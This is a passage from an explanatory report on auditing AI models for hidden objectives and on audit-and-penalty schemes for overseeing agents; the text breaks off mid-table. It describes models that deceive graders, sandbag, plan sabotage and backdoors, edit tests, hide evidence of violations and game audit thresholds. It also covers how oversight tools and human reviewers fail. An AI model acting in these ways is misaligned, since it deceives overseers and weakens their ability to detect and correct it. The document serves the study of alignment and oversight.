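A model that denies having a hidden objective may reveal it when the investigator changes the usual form of a conversation. The investigator can write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue, which is called *prefilling*. The investigator can also ask the model to write the user's next message, or remove the conversation format entirely and have the model continue a piece of text. Training a model not to confess mostly covers its normal answers, so these other kinds of output may still reflect what it learned.

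One AuditBench model praises the work of Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, so an ordinary conversation rarely exposes the behaviour. The investigator used a tool that makes the model write the user's part of a conversation. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

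Developers can also train a model to describe itself. Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known behaviour, and trained one small set of extra weights that made every version report its own behaviour. They then added these weights to models whose behaviours had not been used in the training. With the weights added, a replica of the model trained to flatter reward models reported 16 of its 52 preferences, compared with 2 without them. It never said that it was trying to please a reward model, so someone would still have had to infer the objective from the preferences it reported.

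Pressuring models to confess produces false confessions. Shenoy and colleagues found that their extra weights often made models report behaviours that were in the training set but that the models didn't have. When Sheshadri and colleagues added a vector to models' activations to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. A confession is a useful lead, but the investigator still has to observe the model doing what it confessed to.

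### Good tools and successful investigations

AuditBench compares these methods on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and presenting code written only to pass the tests as a real solution. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour (example conversations or documents describing it) with two kinds of training not to confess it.

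An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
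| Reports from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" vector | 22.3% |

The helper writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers at once. Without the helper, the investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest quarter of the models, those trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

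A tool can find the right evidence and still not help the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. For the model that wrote code just to pass tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator responded to them by asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, reports described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. Developers will overrate a tool if they judge it only by whether its output contains the answer.

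Shenoy and colleagues later reported that their self-description method succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. The real lead may be much smaller, given the 58.0% in the table.

These rates were also measured on an easier task than the one a developer faces. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer has to decide whether a model has a hidden objective at all, so it also needs to know how often a method wrongly flags a faithful agent.

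### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 20% of agents are proxy-seeking, as in the worked example, and that an invented detector flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of faithful agents. Out of 100 agents:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-seeking | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Faithful | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A flagged agent is proxy-seeking with probability 16/24, or two-thirds, so a third of flagged agents are faithful. Among the agents that pass, 4 out of 76, or about 5%, are proxy-seeking.

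The principal can use these probabilities to set two caps on effort, which the formula for the best cap puts at 9.1 for flagged agents and 17.4 for the rest. The expected values are 4.2 and 5.8 respectively. They average 5.4, compared with 5.0 for a single cap and 5.8 for perfect knowledge of each agent's type, so this imperfect detector provides about half the gain over a single cap that a perfect one would. It is as useful as the practice task from the previous section, and remains so even if proxy-seeking agents learn to imitate faithful ones, as long as they still show the signs it detects.

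If a principal took a pass as proof of good intentions and removed the cap from all 76 unflagged agents, the four proxy-seeking ones would do enough damage to lower the average to 3.1, below the 5.0 it could get without a detector.

The result also depends on how common proxy-seeking agents are. If only 2% of agents were proxy-seeking, the same detector would be correct for one in every seven agents it flagged.

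Few measurements of real methods include both error rates, and those that do are discouraging. Shenoy and colleagues applied their method to the two underperforming models from the sandbagging game, and the models claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses. Comparable models that didn't underperform made such claims in 15.8% of responses. If one in five models were sandbagging, one such response would raise the probability that a given model was sandbagging from 20% to only about 34%. More responses from the same model would help less than they seem to, because a model that falsely confesses once will probably do so again.

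The human auditors in that game had done worse. After 160 hours, they flagged all three benign models and only one of the two underperforming ones. In a second phase, they could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full ability of both underperforming models, but training sometimes improved benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to establish an error rate, but the result is far from 80% and 10%.

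### Planted objectives and natural ones

One objection to auditing games is that an objective researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. Researchers usually add the planted objective at the end of training with a concentrated set of examples, which can leave an unusually clear trace.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by planting the same harmless quirks in small models in different ways. The quirks included a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirk with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

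How often the oracle identified the quirk depended heavily on how the researchers planted it. The average rate was 41.1% in models trained directly, but 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk from the ordinary outputs of those first models. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into a normal stage of the model's original training, which is probably the closest of these methods to how a quirk would arise naturally. Diluting the examples with unrelated text had no consistent effect.

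The best results also required a comparison with the model from before the quirk was planted. A developer looking for an objective that formed gradually may not have a suitable earlier version. Shenoy and colleagues' method had a similar limitation with two AuditBench behaviours. It reported them in 22% and 26% of responses when they were new to the model, but in only 8% and 10% when the model already had them while the method was being developed.

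Planting an objective can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer with a single word, and damaged their ability to hold a conversation. An investigator who asked a model to explain its decision could get no explanation. The researchers retrained the models by a gentler method. The models whose general abilities recovered most also became easier to read with the *logit lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. This is only a correlation, and it held only for that tool, but it means that a failed audit of a planted model may partly reflect damage to the model.

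The model that flatters reward models also differs from a natural proxy-seeking agent in that it has read a description of its own objective. An investigator succeeds by showing that the model knows it is exploiting known errors. OpenAI's models did not need such knowledge to start mentioning goblins, and an investigator who searched them for the concept of a faulty reward might have found nothing. But nobody had trained those models to hide the habit, so it showed in their ordinary answers.

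The success rate on models with planted objectives therefore can't be used as an estimate of the rate on models with natural ones, which could be higher or lower. Developers could learn more by having investigators who don't know the cause test the tools on past model versions later found to have natural faults, such as the goblins.

### Audits of models before release

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers gave an auditor five versions of Claude, including three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated tool produced about 2,100 test conversations, and the auditor had two hours to review the results. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

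The automated tool alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It correctly marked nearly every incriminating conversation, but its averages and summaries covered thousands of others, many with milder faults, and this obscured the other two saboteurs. The person found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one of them continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

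Audits of real models have found causes of bad behaviour as well as signs of it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the model's activations showed it had come to represent the user as a non-native English speaker long before it answered. This led the auditors to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

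The same method can show whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Signs of recognition appeared in more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Here too, a conversation about testing can be mistaken for one in which the model believes it is being tested.

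The finding closest to proxy-seeking comes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. During training, a task required the model to avoid macros, which are shortcuts for repeated commands. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written output didn't explain why, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. Anyone who reads the code can see the false line, but the evidence for the motive depends on those descriptions. A single transcript also can't show whether misleading the grader was a lasting aim of the model or a trick it used on one task.

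## Random audits and penalties

A principal that can't tell which agents are proxy-seeking can try to make proxy-seeking unprofitable for all of them. It lets the agents work, checks the true value of a random sample of their results, and penalises any over-optimisation it finds. Because it audits the work, the principal doesn't need to know which type of agent produced it.

The standard theory comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the size of the punishment. Suppose a driver can save $10 by not paying for parking. If inspectors check 5% of cars and the fine is $300, not paying costs the driver $15 on average, so it isn't worthwhile. A 50% chance of a $30 fine has the same average cost. A *risk-neutral* driver, who cares only about averages, responds to both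 in the same way, because the only thing that matters is

expected fine = probability of an audit × fine

Inspectors have to be paid, while a larger fine costs the authorities almost nothing, so rare audits with large fines are preferable in the model. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies agents that can fake the features a classifier judges them on. It likewise finds that the probability of detection and the size of the penalty affect behaviour only through their product, but that two combinations with the same product can still differ in how well off they leave everyone.

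### The right fine in the worked example

Suppose an audit reveals whether a task was light or heavy, and the principal fines the agent for each unit of effort beyond the best level for that task. The fine is subtracted from a proxy-seeking agent's score.

The best effort on a light task is 5. At that point, another unit of effort adds 1 to the agent's score and costs it 0.025 × 5 = 0.125, for a net gain of 0.875. An expected fine of 0.875 for each unit above the best level cancels this gain, and later units are worth even less to the agent. On a heavy task, where the best effort is 20, the net gain from another unit is only 0.5, so the same fine is more than enough. Effort below the best level isn't fined, so the agent has no reason to do too little. It stops at the best level on both kinds of task, and the principal gets 6.25 per task from either type of agent, before audit costs.

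This is 1.25 more than the principal gets from the best single cap, so audits are the better choice if they cost less than 1.25 per task. The principal could audit every task and charge 0.875 per unit, audit 10% of tasks and charge 8.75, or audit 1% and charge 87.5. Audits would remain the better choice as long as each one cost less than 12.5 at the 10% rate, or less than 125 at the 1% rate.

A fine that is too small still helps. With an expected fine of 0.5 per unit, a proxy-seeking agent works up to 20 on every task, and the principal expects 4.0, the same as with a cap of 20. If audits miss half of the excess on average, the principal has to double the fine to compensate.

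### Making an agent's report believable

Without audits, the principal can't base its caps on an agent's report of whether a task is light or heavy. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, show how audits can make such reports believable. Their agents are people claiming benefits or credit, but the problem has the same structure. Each claimant has a private type, reports a type, and receives the payment for the type reported. The principal announces how often it will audit each kind of report and penalises the false ones it finds. A false claim is worth

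payment − probability of an audit × penalty

In one example, half the claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. The penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and each audit costs the principal 1. A claimant entitled to 1 will lie if 2 − 4*p* is more than 1, where *p* is the probability of an audit, so *p* has to be above one quarter to deter lying. The principal doesn't need to audit claims for 1, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

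With *p* just above one quarter, everyone is honest and the principal gets almost 1.875 per claimant. At exactly one quarter, honesty and lying are equally attractive, and if everyone entitled to 1 lies, the principal gets only 0.25. Das and colleagues assume that claimants will settle on whichever stable outcome is worst for the principal, so auditing at a rate slightly above the threshold is safer. They also prove that a larger penalty never hurts the principal, because the principal can audit proportionally less. As long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments, the principal gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the reports it receives.

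In the worked example, the principal could cap effort at 5 for agents that report a light task and at 20 for those that report a heavy one. A proxy-seeking agent with a light task could then raise its score minus cost from 4.7 to 15 by reporting a heavy one. An expected penalty of just over 10.3 for a false report is enough to prevent this. The principal again gets 6.25 per task before audit costs. It has to audit only reports of heavy tasks, which are half of all reports if agents are honest.

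### Audits during training

Wang and colleagues tested whether only the expected fine matters when a model learns by reinforcement learning. They used the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, a combination for which gold reward had levelled off while the proxy kept rising. Most responses earned their proxy score as usual. An audited response instead earned

gold score − *F* × (unbacked score above a tolerance)

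The unbacked score is the proxy score minus the gold score, and *F* is the fine per unit. The tolerance was the level that one in ten responses exceeded before this training began. The team tried audit probabilities of 2%, 5% and 20%, with fines of 50, 20 and 5, so the probability times the fine was always 1. They ran each combination three times, for 600 steps each time.

The audits fed gold scores into training, so gold reward was no longer an independent measure of quality. The team instead relied mainly on its two Gemma judges, which compared each final policy's responses with the starting policy's on 300 prompts. The last column gives the capture index, the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in gold reward. The index is negative if gold reward rose by more than the proxy.

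| Training method | Judged win rate over starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% audited, fine of 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% audited, fine of 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% audited, fine of 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| 5% audited, no fine | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits, fine of 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold score for every response, no fine | 75.7% | −0.26 |
| Length penalty | 60.4% | 0.60 |
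| Lower score of two reward models | 61.4% | 0.22 |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit probability (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5), whereas Becker's model predicts the same result for the three combinations with equal expected fines. Rare audits with severe penalties barely improved on no audits. Most of the rise came between audit probabilities of 2% and 5%, and the runs at 5% varied more than the others, so it is uncertain how much a developer would gain by raising the probability above 5%.

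The rare audits changed the policy enough to halve the capture index. Together, the index and the gold scores imply that the gain in the proxy fell from about 2.0 to 1.55 standard deviations. The policy gave up much of the proxy score that gold reward did not support, but its responses hardly improved, since gold reward ended almost where it would have without audits.

### Why equal expected fines had unequal effects

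Becker's offender knows the odds of being fined and can work out the average fine, whereas a policy in training only receives individual rewards, each of which adjusts its weights. For a response one unit above the tolerance, the expected fine was 1 at every audit rate, but its standard deviation was 7 at a 2% rate and 2 at 20%. Of the 512 responses in each training step, about 10 were audited at the lower rate and about 100 at the higher one.

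The training algorithm scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. With 2% audits, the lowest-scoring response was 28.7 points below its comparison group, compared with 7.5 points with 20% audits and 1.3 with none. A few heavily fined responses therefore dominated each update. A large fine on one response also raises the relative scores of the others for that prompt, regardless of their content.

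Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to this noise, but they did not test the explanation directly. A developer could test it by using larger batches or limiting extreme values in the updates. If rare audits then worked as well as frequent ones, the advantage of frequent audits would be specific to this training algorithm and not a general rule about deterrence.

Frequent audits may also help because they give the policy more gold scores to learn from. The no-fine condition, which replaced the proxy with the gold score for 5% of responses, was meant to check this. It raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and adding a fine brought the total gain to 4.3 points, which suggests that the fine accounted for most of the gain at that audit rate. But the team didn't run a no-fine condition at 20%, where the policy receives four times as many gold scores. The extra information might explain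 a larger share of the 4.8-point gain there.

These results apply to policies that are still learning. Once an agent's weights are fixed, a penalty can deter it only if it expects the penalty and acts on that expectation. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied models that could cheat on programming tasks by writing a solution for specific test cases or editing the test file against instructions. A stated threat of review deterred one of the models registered for the study, while a stated rule deterred all of them. Becker's model does not obviously explain why a rule would work better than a threat. The models may have learned to follow written rules without weighing the penalty for breaking them. If so, the principal would need to find out which rules they follow, as well as how large a fine to threaten.

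### Choosing which outputs to audit

A principal with a limited budget might want to audit the most suspicious outputs. In the targeted condition, Wang and colleagues audited a response whenever the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than the Llama one did. They set the threshold to select 5% of the starting policy's responses. As training changed the policy, the two models' scores diverged more often, and the share of audited responses rose to 8.2%.

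Targeted audits produced the highest win rate of any method that audited only some responses. But they raised the win rate by 0.26 percentage points per thousand audits, about the same as random audits at a 5% rate (0.28 points). The number of random audits is also predictable.

Random audits compare less favourably at higher rates. At 20%, they added only about 0.08 points per thousand, and targeted audits achieved a higher win rate with fewer than half as many checks. The team didn't run random audits at about 8%, which would have been the fairest comparison. At the planned budget of 5%, targeted audits led by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −1.0 to 5.3.

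An agent can also try to evade a predictable rule. Economists who study taxes look for *bunching*, which is an unusually large number of taxpayers just below a threshold that would bring closer scrutiny. The team looked for the same pattern in the training responses. Just below the threshold for targeted audits, there were 3.7% more responses than a smooth curve would predict. With random audits, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%. Evasion would produce a difference in this direction, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The growing share of responses above the threshold also shows that the policy wasn't avoiding audits on a large scale.

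An audit rule is easier to exploit if it depends on what the agent says about itself. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that reports how much each factor influenced its answer, and an auditor that checks factors in proportion to their reported importance. If the auditor can make one check and the model gives three factors weights of 6, 3 and 1, the first factor has a 60% chance of being checked. If the model lowers that weight to 1, the chance falls to 20%, and if it reports no important factors, it faces no checks. A bonus for each reported factor removes the incentive to leave factors out, but the model can then gain by exaggerating factors that had no influence.

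Rules that depend on the size of a violation have a similar weakness. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* finds that when larger fakes are easier to detect, an agent may do better by spreading its faking across several features. A coding agent might likewise make many small unauthorised changes to avoid a rule that flags large ones.

### Cheaper substitutes for audits

The last two rows of the table show two common remedies that need no gold scores during training. Both produced a lower win rate than training with no remedy.

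The *length penalty* deducts points for longer responses. The team chose a penalty that kept responses close to their original length in short trial runs, but over the full 600 steps, average length fell to 152 tokens, compared with 424 without the penalty. The responses also lost much of their value, and the capture index rose to 0.60. Length had accounted for at most about a fifth of the unbacked gain in this combination, so the penalty did not address most of the problem.

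The other remedy scored each response with both the Qwen and Llama reward models and used the lower score, so a response had to satisfy both models to do well. Responses grew to an average of 728 tokens. The capture index was only 0.22 and gold reward was slightly higher than without the remedy, but the judges liked the responses less. A developer who relied on the capture index would have counted this as a success. The evidence against this remedy is weaker than the evidence against the length penalty, because the two runs differed considerably.

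Neither remedy checks whether a response is correct, which may explain the poor results.

### An auditor that also learns

In all these methods, the principal fixes the audit rate in advance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if the auditor is itself an AI model that learns when an audit is worthwhile. A *solver* produces an answer, and the auditor decides whether to challenge it. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that a reward makes a behaviour more likely through training, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

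The solver gets some benefit, Ω, from a bad answer, for instance because earlier training rewarded confident guesses. It also gets a reward of *r*ᴀ if its answer is good or nobody checks it, and a lower reward of *r*ᴍ if an audit finds that the answer is bad. Good answers are worthwhile for the solver if

probability of an audit × (*r*ᴀ − *r*ᴍ) > Ω

This is Becker's condition again. The auditor is rewarded for catching a bad answer and penalised for challenging a good one, and it bears a cost for each audit. If nearly all answers are good, it loses by auditing.

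For example, suppose Ω is 0.5, *r*ᴀ is 1 and *r*ᴍ is −1. The auditor earns 1 for a catch, and loses 0.5 for a false alarm and 0.1 for each audit. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour if the auditor checks 25% of answers and the solver gives good answers 60% of the time. If the designer uses a larger penalty to double the gap between *r*ᴀ and *r*ᴍ, the equilibrium audit rate falls to 12.5%, but the share of good answers stays at 60%. To improve the answers, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the reward for a catch to 4 would bring the share of good answers to 87%.

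An auditor that learns from experience will stop checking if the solver always behaves well, and the solver can then profit from bad answers. Das and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the principal commits to an audit rate even when everyone is honest. Agarwal and colleagues study an auditor without that commitment. They show that, under their assumptions, no pair of fixed choices by the solver and auditor is stable. There is an equilibrium in which both randomise, but training won't necessarily reach it. They therefore change the rewards during training to try to keep the solver's answers good without many audits.

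### What the solver and auditor achieved

In the experiment, both models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote code or declined. The auditor read the code and could write one test that it expected the code to fail. Existing tests determined whether the code was really correct. The researchers gave each outcome a value to the principal:

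| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct code, no challenge | 1.0 |
| Wrong code that the auditor catches | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct code that the auditor challenges | −0.3 |
| Wrong code that the auditor misses | −1.0 |

The models trained on rewards set by a controller, not directly on these values. The controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, trained the solver and then the auditor with it, and measured the resulting value to the principal on separate problems. It then used the result to choose the next set. The method, Thompson sampling, favours rewards that have worked well but keeps trying those it has little evidence about. Training lasted 80 rounds.

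Before training, the solver submitted wrong code on 61.9% of attempts at the test problems, counting those where it declined. With the controller, this fell to 28.6%. The best of the main comparison methods, which used one fixed set of rewards for the solver and auditor, ended at 59.8%, so the rate with the controller was 52% lower. Training the solver alone for the same number of optimisation steps left the rate at 62.2%. In a separate test without an auditor, rewarding the solver for declining made it decline nearly everything.

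The benefit carried over only partly to LiveCodeBench, a different set of programming problems. The solver submitted wrong code on 56.8% of 400 tasks, compared with 84.0% after training with simple fixed rewards for correctness. When it answered, it was right more often than the other solvers, but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the solver with fixed correctness rewards. It also did worse than the original model when measured by the principal's values. Part of the fall in wrong answers therefore came with a loss of useful work, which a principal might accept for a bank's payment software but not for a quick prototype.

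Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so another run could give a noticeably different result. Their confidence intervals reflect variation among problems, not among training runs. The stated preference is for declining over submitting wrong code, but under the outcome values, wrong code is worth more on average than no answer if the auditor catches more than about 73% of errors.

### When the truth is hard to check

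These methods all require someone to be able to check, at least occasionally, how good an agent's work actually is. Agarwal and colleagues had program tests, and Wang and colleagues treated two larger reward models as the truth. A critic could object that a developer with a reliable check has already solved much of the problem. It is harder to get good behaviour where nobody can check the answer, and penalties don't obviously help with that.

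Agarwal and colleagues respond that an expensive, imperfect check is acceptable because the principal needs it only when the auditor raises a challenge. In areas without definite tests, they suggest settling challenges by debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. They extend their theory to unreliable verdicts. But they acknowledge that code provides unusually clean feedback, and their experiments don't test debate or any other disputed verdict.

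The reply is reasonable if audit mistakes are random. Suppose audits in the worked example mistake a light task for a heavy one, or the reverse, in 30% of cases. The principal can raise the expected fine from 0.875 to 1.25 per unit to make up for light tasks that are judged heavy. On a heavy task, a proxy-seeking agent then expects to lose 0.375 to mistaken fines on each unit between 5 and 20, but each unit is worth at least 0.5 to it, so it still works up to 20. The principal can tolerate errors in up to about 36% of audits this way. Beyond that, a fine large enough to prevent excess on light tasks makes the agent do too little on heavy ones.

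Predictable errors by the judge are more serious. If a judge usually accepts confident but false explanations, more audits will reward the agent for producing them. The verdict is then another proxy, and a larger fine only strengthens the agent's incentive to optimise it. Successful audits of code or other easily tested work are therefore limited evidence that audits will work for tasks such as strategic advice, where the consequences may take years to appear.

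### Agents that hide the evidence

An agent can also respond to the threat of an audit by making its excess harder to find. In the worked example, a proxy-seeking agent on a light task earns 20 in score minus cost if it works as hard as it likes, and 4.7 if it stops at the right effort. It would therefore hide the excess completely if it could do so at a cost of less than 15.3, and no fine would deter it. A cap of 20 would reduce the gain from hiding to 10.3 without ever restricting a faithful agent, so an enforceable cap makes audits harder to defeat.

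Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study concealment in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). According to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence survives attempts to hide it, agents can't tell beforehand which actions will be audited, and the provider can make the penalties strong enough. The result is theoretical, and the study doesn't measure how often real agents conceal violations.

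In the model, more frequent audits also deter some agents but make the remaining violators try harder to hide what they did. A company that found fewer violations after increasing its audits could therefore be seeing better behaviour, better concealment or both. To tell these apart, it would need records that agents can't alter.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports that Wijk and colleagues found interest in tampering with records during the Hugging Face attack, and made-up tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. In the paper's own experiment, agents could not alter their logs, but their reports were still a weak safeguard against cheating. A principal that audits only an agent's account of its work may therefore miss violations that an independent log would show.

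Gans and Holden also examine tasks that an agent can't complete legitimately. If the agent gets credit only for completion, and the worst consequence of cheating is losing that credit, it has nothing to lose by cheating. Suppose completion earns 1 and the principal audits 10% of tasks. Cheating then earns 0.9 on average before any fine, so the fine has to be more than 9 to make stopping preferable. If the agent also gets 0.3 for stopping when it recognises that the task is impossible, a fine of just over 6 is enough. But the principal then has to check that the task was impossible, or an agent could collect the 0.3 by giving up on work it could have done.

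## Overseers with limited attention, knowledge or loyalty

Caps and audits work only as well as the overseer who applies them. A human reviewer may stop paying attention or understand the situation less well than the agent. AI systems can review far more work than people can, but may have aims of their own.

### Paying a reviewer to stay alert

An employer usually can't see how carefully a reviewer checks an AI system's output. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that careful review becomes more expensive as the AI system improves. When errors are rare, a careless reviewer seldom lets one through, so the employer has to pay more to make care worthwhile for the reviewer.

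*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats this as a special case of a broader result. In a simple version of its model, the AI system makes an error with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching an error. This effort costs the reviewer ½*e*². The employer pays *R* for each final output that is correct and nothing for a wrong one. Effort raises the chance of payment only when the system has made an error, so each unit of effort adds *pR* to the reviewer's expected pay, and the reviewer chooses *e* = *pR*. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer has to set *R* at 0.8/*p*.

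| Error rate | Payment per correct output | Average pay per output | Losses that review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3.84 | 160 |
| 5% | 16 | 15.84 | 40 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 799.84 | 0.8 |

The last column assumes that each uncaught error costs the employer 1,000. The reviewer bears an effort cost of 0.32 per output in every row, so nearly all of the extra pay is an incentive rather than compensation for the work.

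A better AI system can therefore leave the employer worse off. At an error rate of 4%, the employer can pay 25 per output for perfect checking and lose nothing to errors. At 3%, perfect checking would cost 33, so the employer is better off skipping review and losing 30 to errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that firms in this position may delay the better system, run it without human review, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

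The sums are so large partly because the model rules out fines. At an error rate of 1%, the employer could instead pay a wage of 0.48 per output and fine the reviewer 80 for each missed error. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.8, and the wage would just cover that effort and the average fine of 0.16. This is Becker's case for rare, heavy fines. But a fine of 80 equals the wage for 167 outputs, and at an error rate of 0.1% the fine would equal the wage for 1,667. At some point the fine would exceed what the reviewer can pay or what is legal.

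Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, a reviewer's pay must rise as errors become rarer, although some rules may slow the rise. If pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, it must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. For any other rule, with a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the proven minimum grows with log(1/*p*). When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the second only threefold. The second is only a lower bound, however, so a rule that cheap may not exist.

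### Making checks worthwhile

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer makes the AI system give a wrong answer on a random share of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.8. Average pay is 0.64 per output, however reliable the system is on the other tasks.

The employer must know the right answers to the planted tasks, and the reviewer must be unable to spot those tasks without checking them. Yin and colleagues suggest creating them by altering the system's answers or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Neither method covers a kind of fault that nobody has recognised yet. Yin and colleagues report that planted errors, combined with a better choice of which items to label, cut the cost of equally precise estimates by about 80% for survey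 data and 70% for protein data. However, these tests used the model's formula to set the reviewers' effort, so they don't show that real people would respond this way.

It also helps if the system fails in predictable places. Suppose it makes errors in 1% of outputs, all within a recognisable 5% of tasks, where the error rate is 20%. The reviewer can ignore the other tasks. The employer then pays 3.84 for each output in that group, which lowers the average payment across all outputs from 79.84 to 0.19, and the reviewer still catches 80% of the errors.

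Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey. If people have the final say but little reason to make an effort, the best AI design may be one that tends to recommend what they don't want, because they then have to pay attention to get their way.

### How people review AI in practice

An experiment by Dell'Acqua fits the theory. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with high-quality AI help spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly. Those with a system that was only 75% accurate stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

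Even attentive overseers can misjudge an AI's advice. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a study of hundreds of radiologists in which those with an AI tool did about as well as those without one, even though the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. Those with the tool gave its opinion too little weight and overlooked that it was often based on the same information they had. Higher pay for vigilance would not obviously correct either mistake.

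Reviewers can also misjudge how good the system is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects, each done jointly with an AI system. If the worker judges the system accurately, a larger system always improves their joint results, because the worker can safely spend less time on each project. A worwho overrates the system spends too little time on each, and over some range a larger system makes the results worse. Underrating the system only slows the improvement. Qi and Wang cite a real example of misjudgement, a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had saved them time when they had taken 19% longer.

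Oversight may also wear down the overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together research on *approval fatigue*, in which users who face constant requests for permission stop reading them, and on the loss of skill that follows when people stop doing the work themselves. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from users' own accounts, but it explains why even a well-paid overseer who fully intends to do the job might fail.

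*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill, assuming that they learn only when the AI system fails. The share is *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*), where *π* is the system's failure rate, *φ* is how fast people learn from failures, and *γ* is how fast unused skill fades. If *φ* equals *γ*, they must work 91% of cases when the system fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. The assumption is doubtful, since a radiologist presumably also learns from scans that the system reads correctly. But the share still rises with reliability unless those scans teach as much as the ones the system misreads.

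### When checking is the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the concern about scarce attention to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the first, while human time and experience limit the second. The *measurability gap* is the gap between what agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify. Tasks fall into four groups:

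| | People can afford to verify | People can't afford to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
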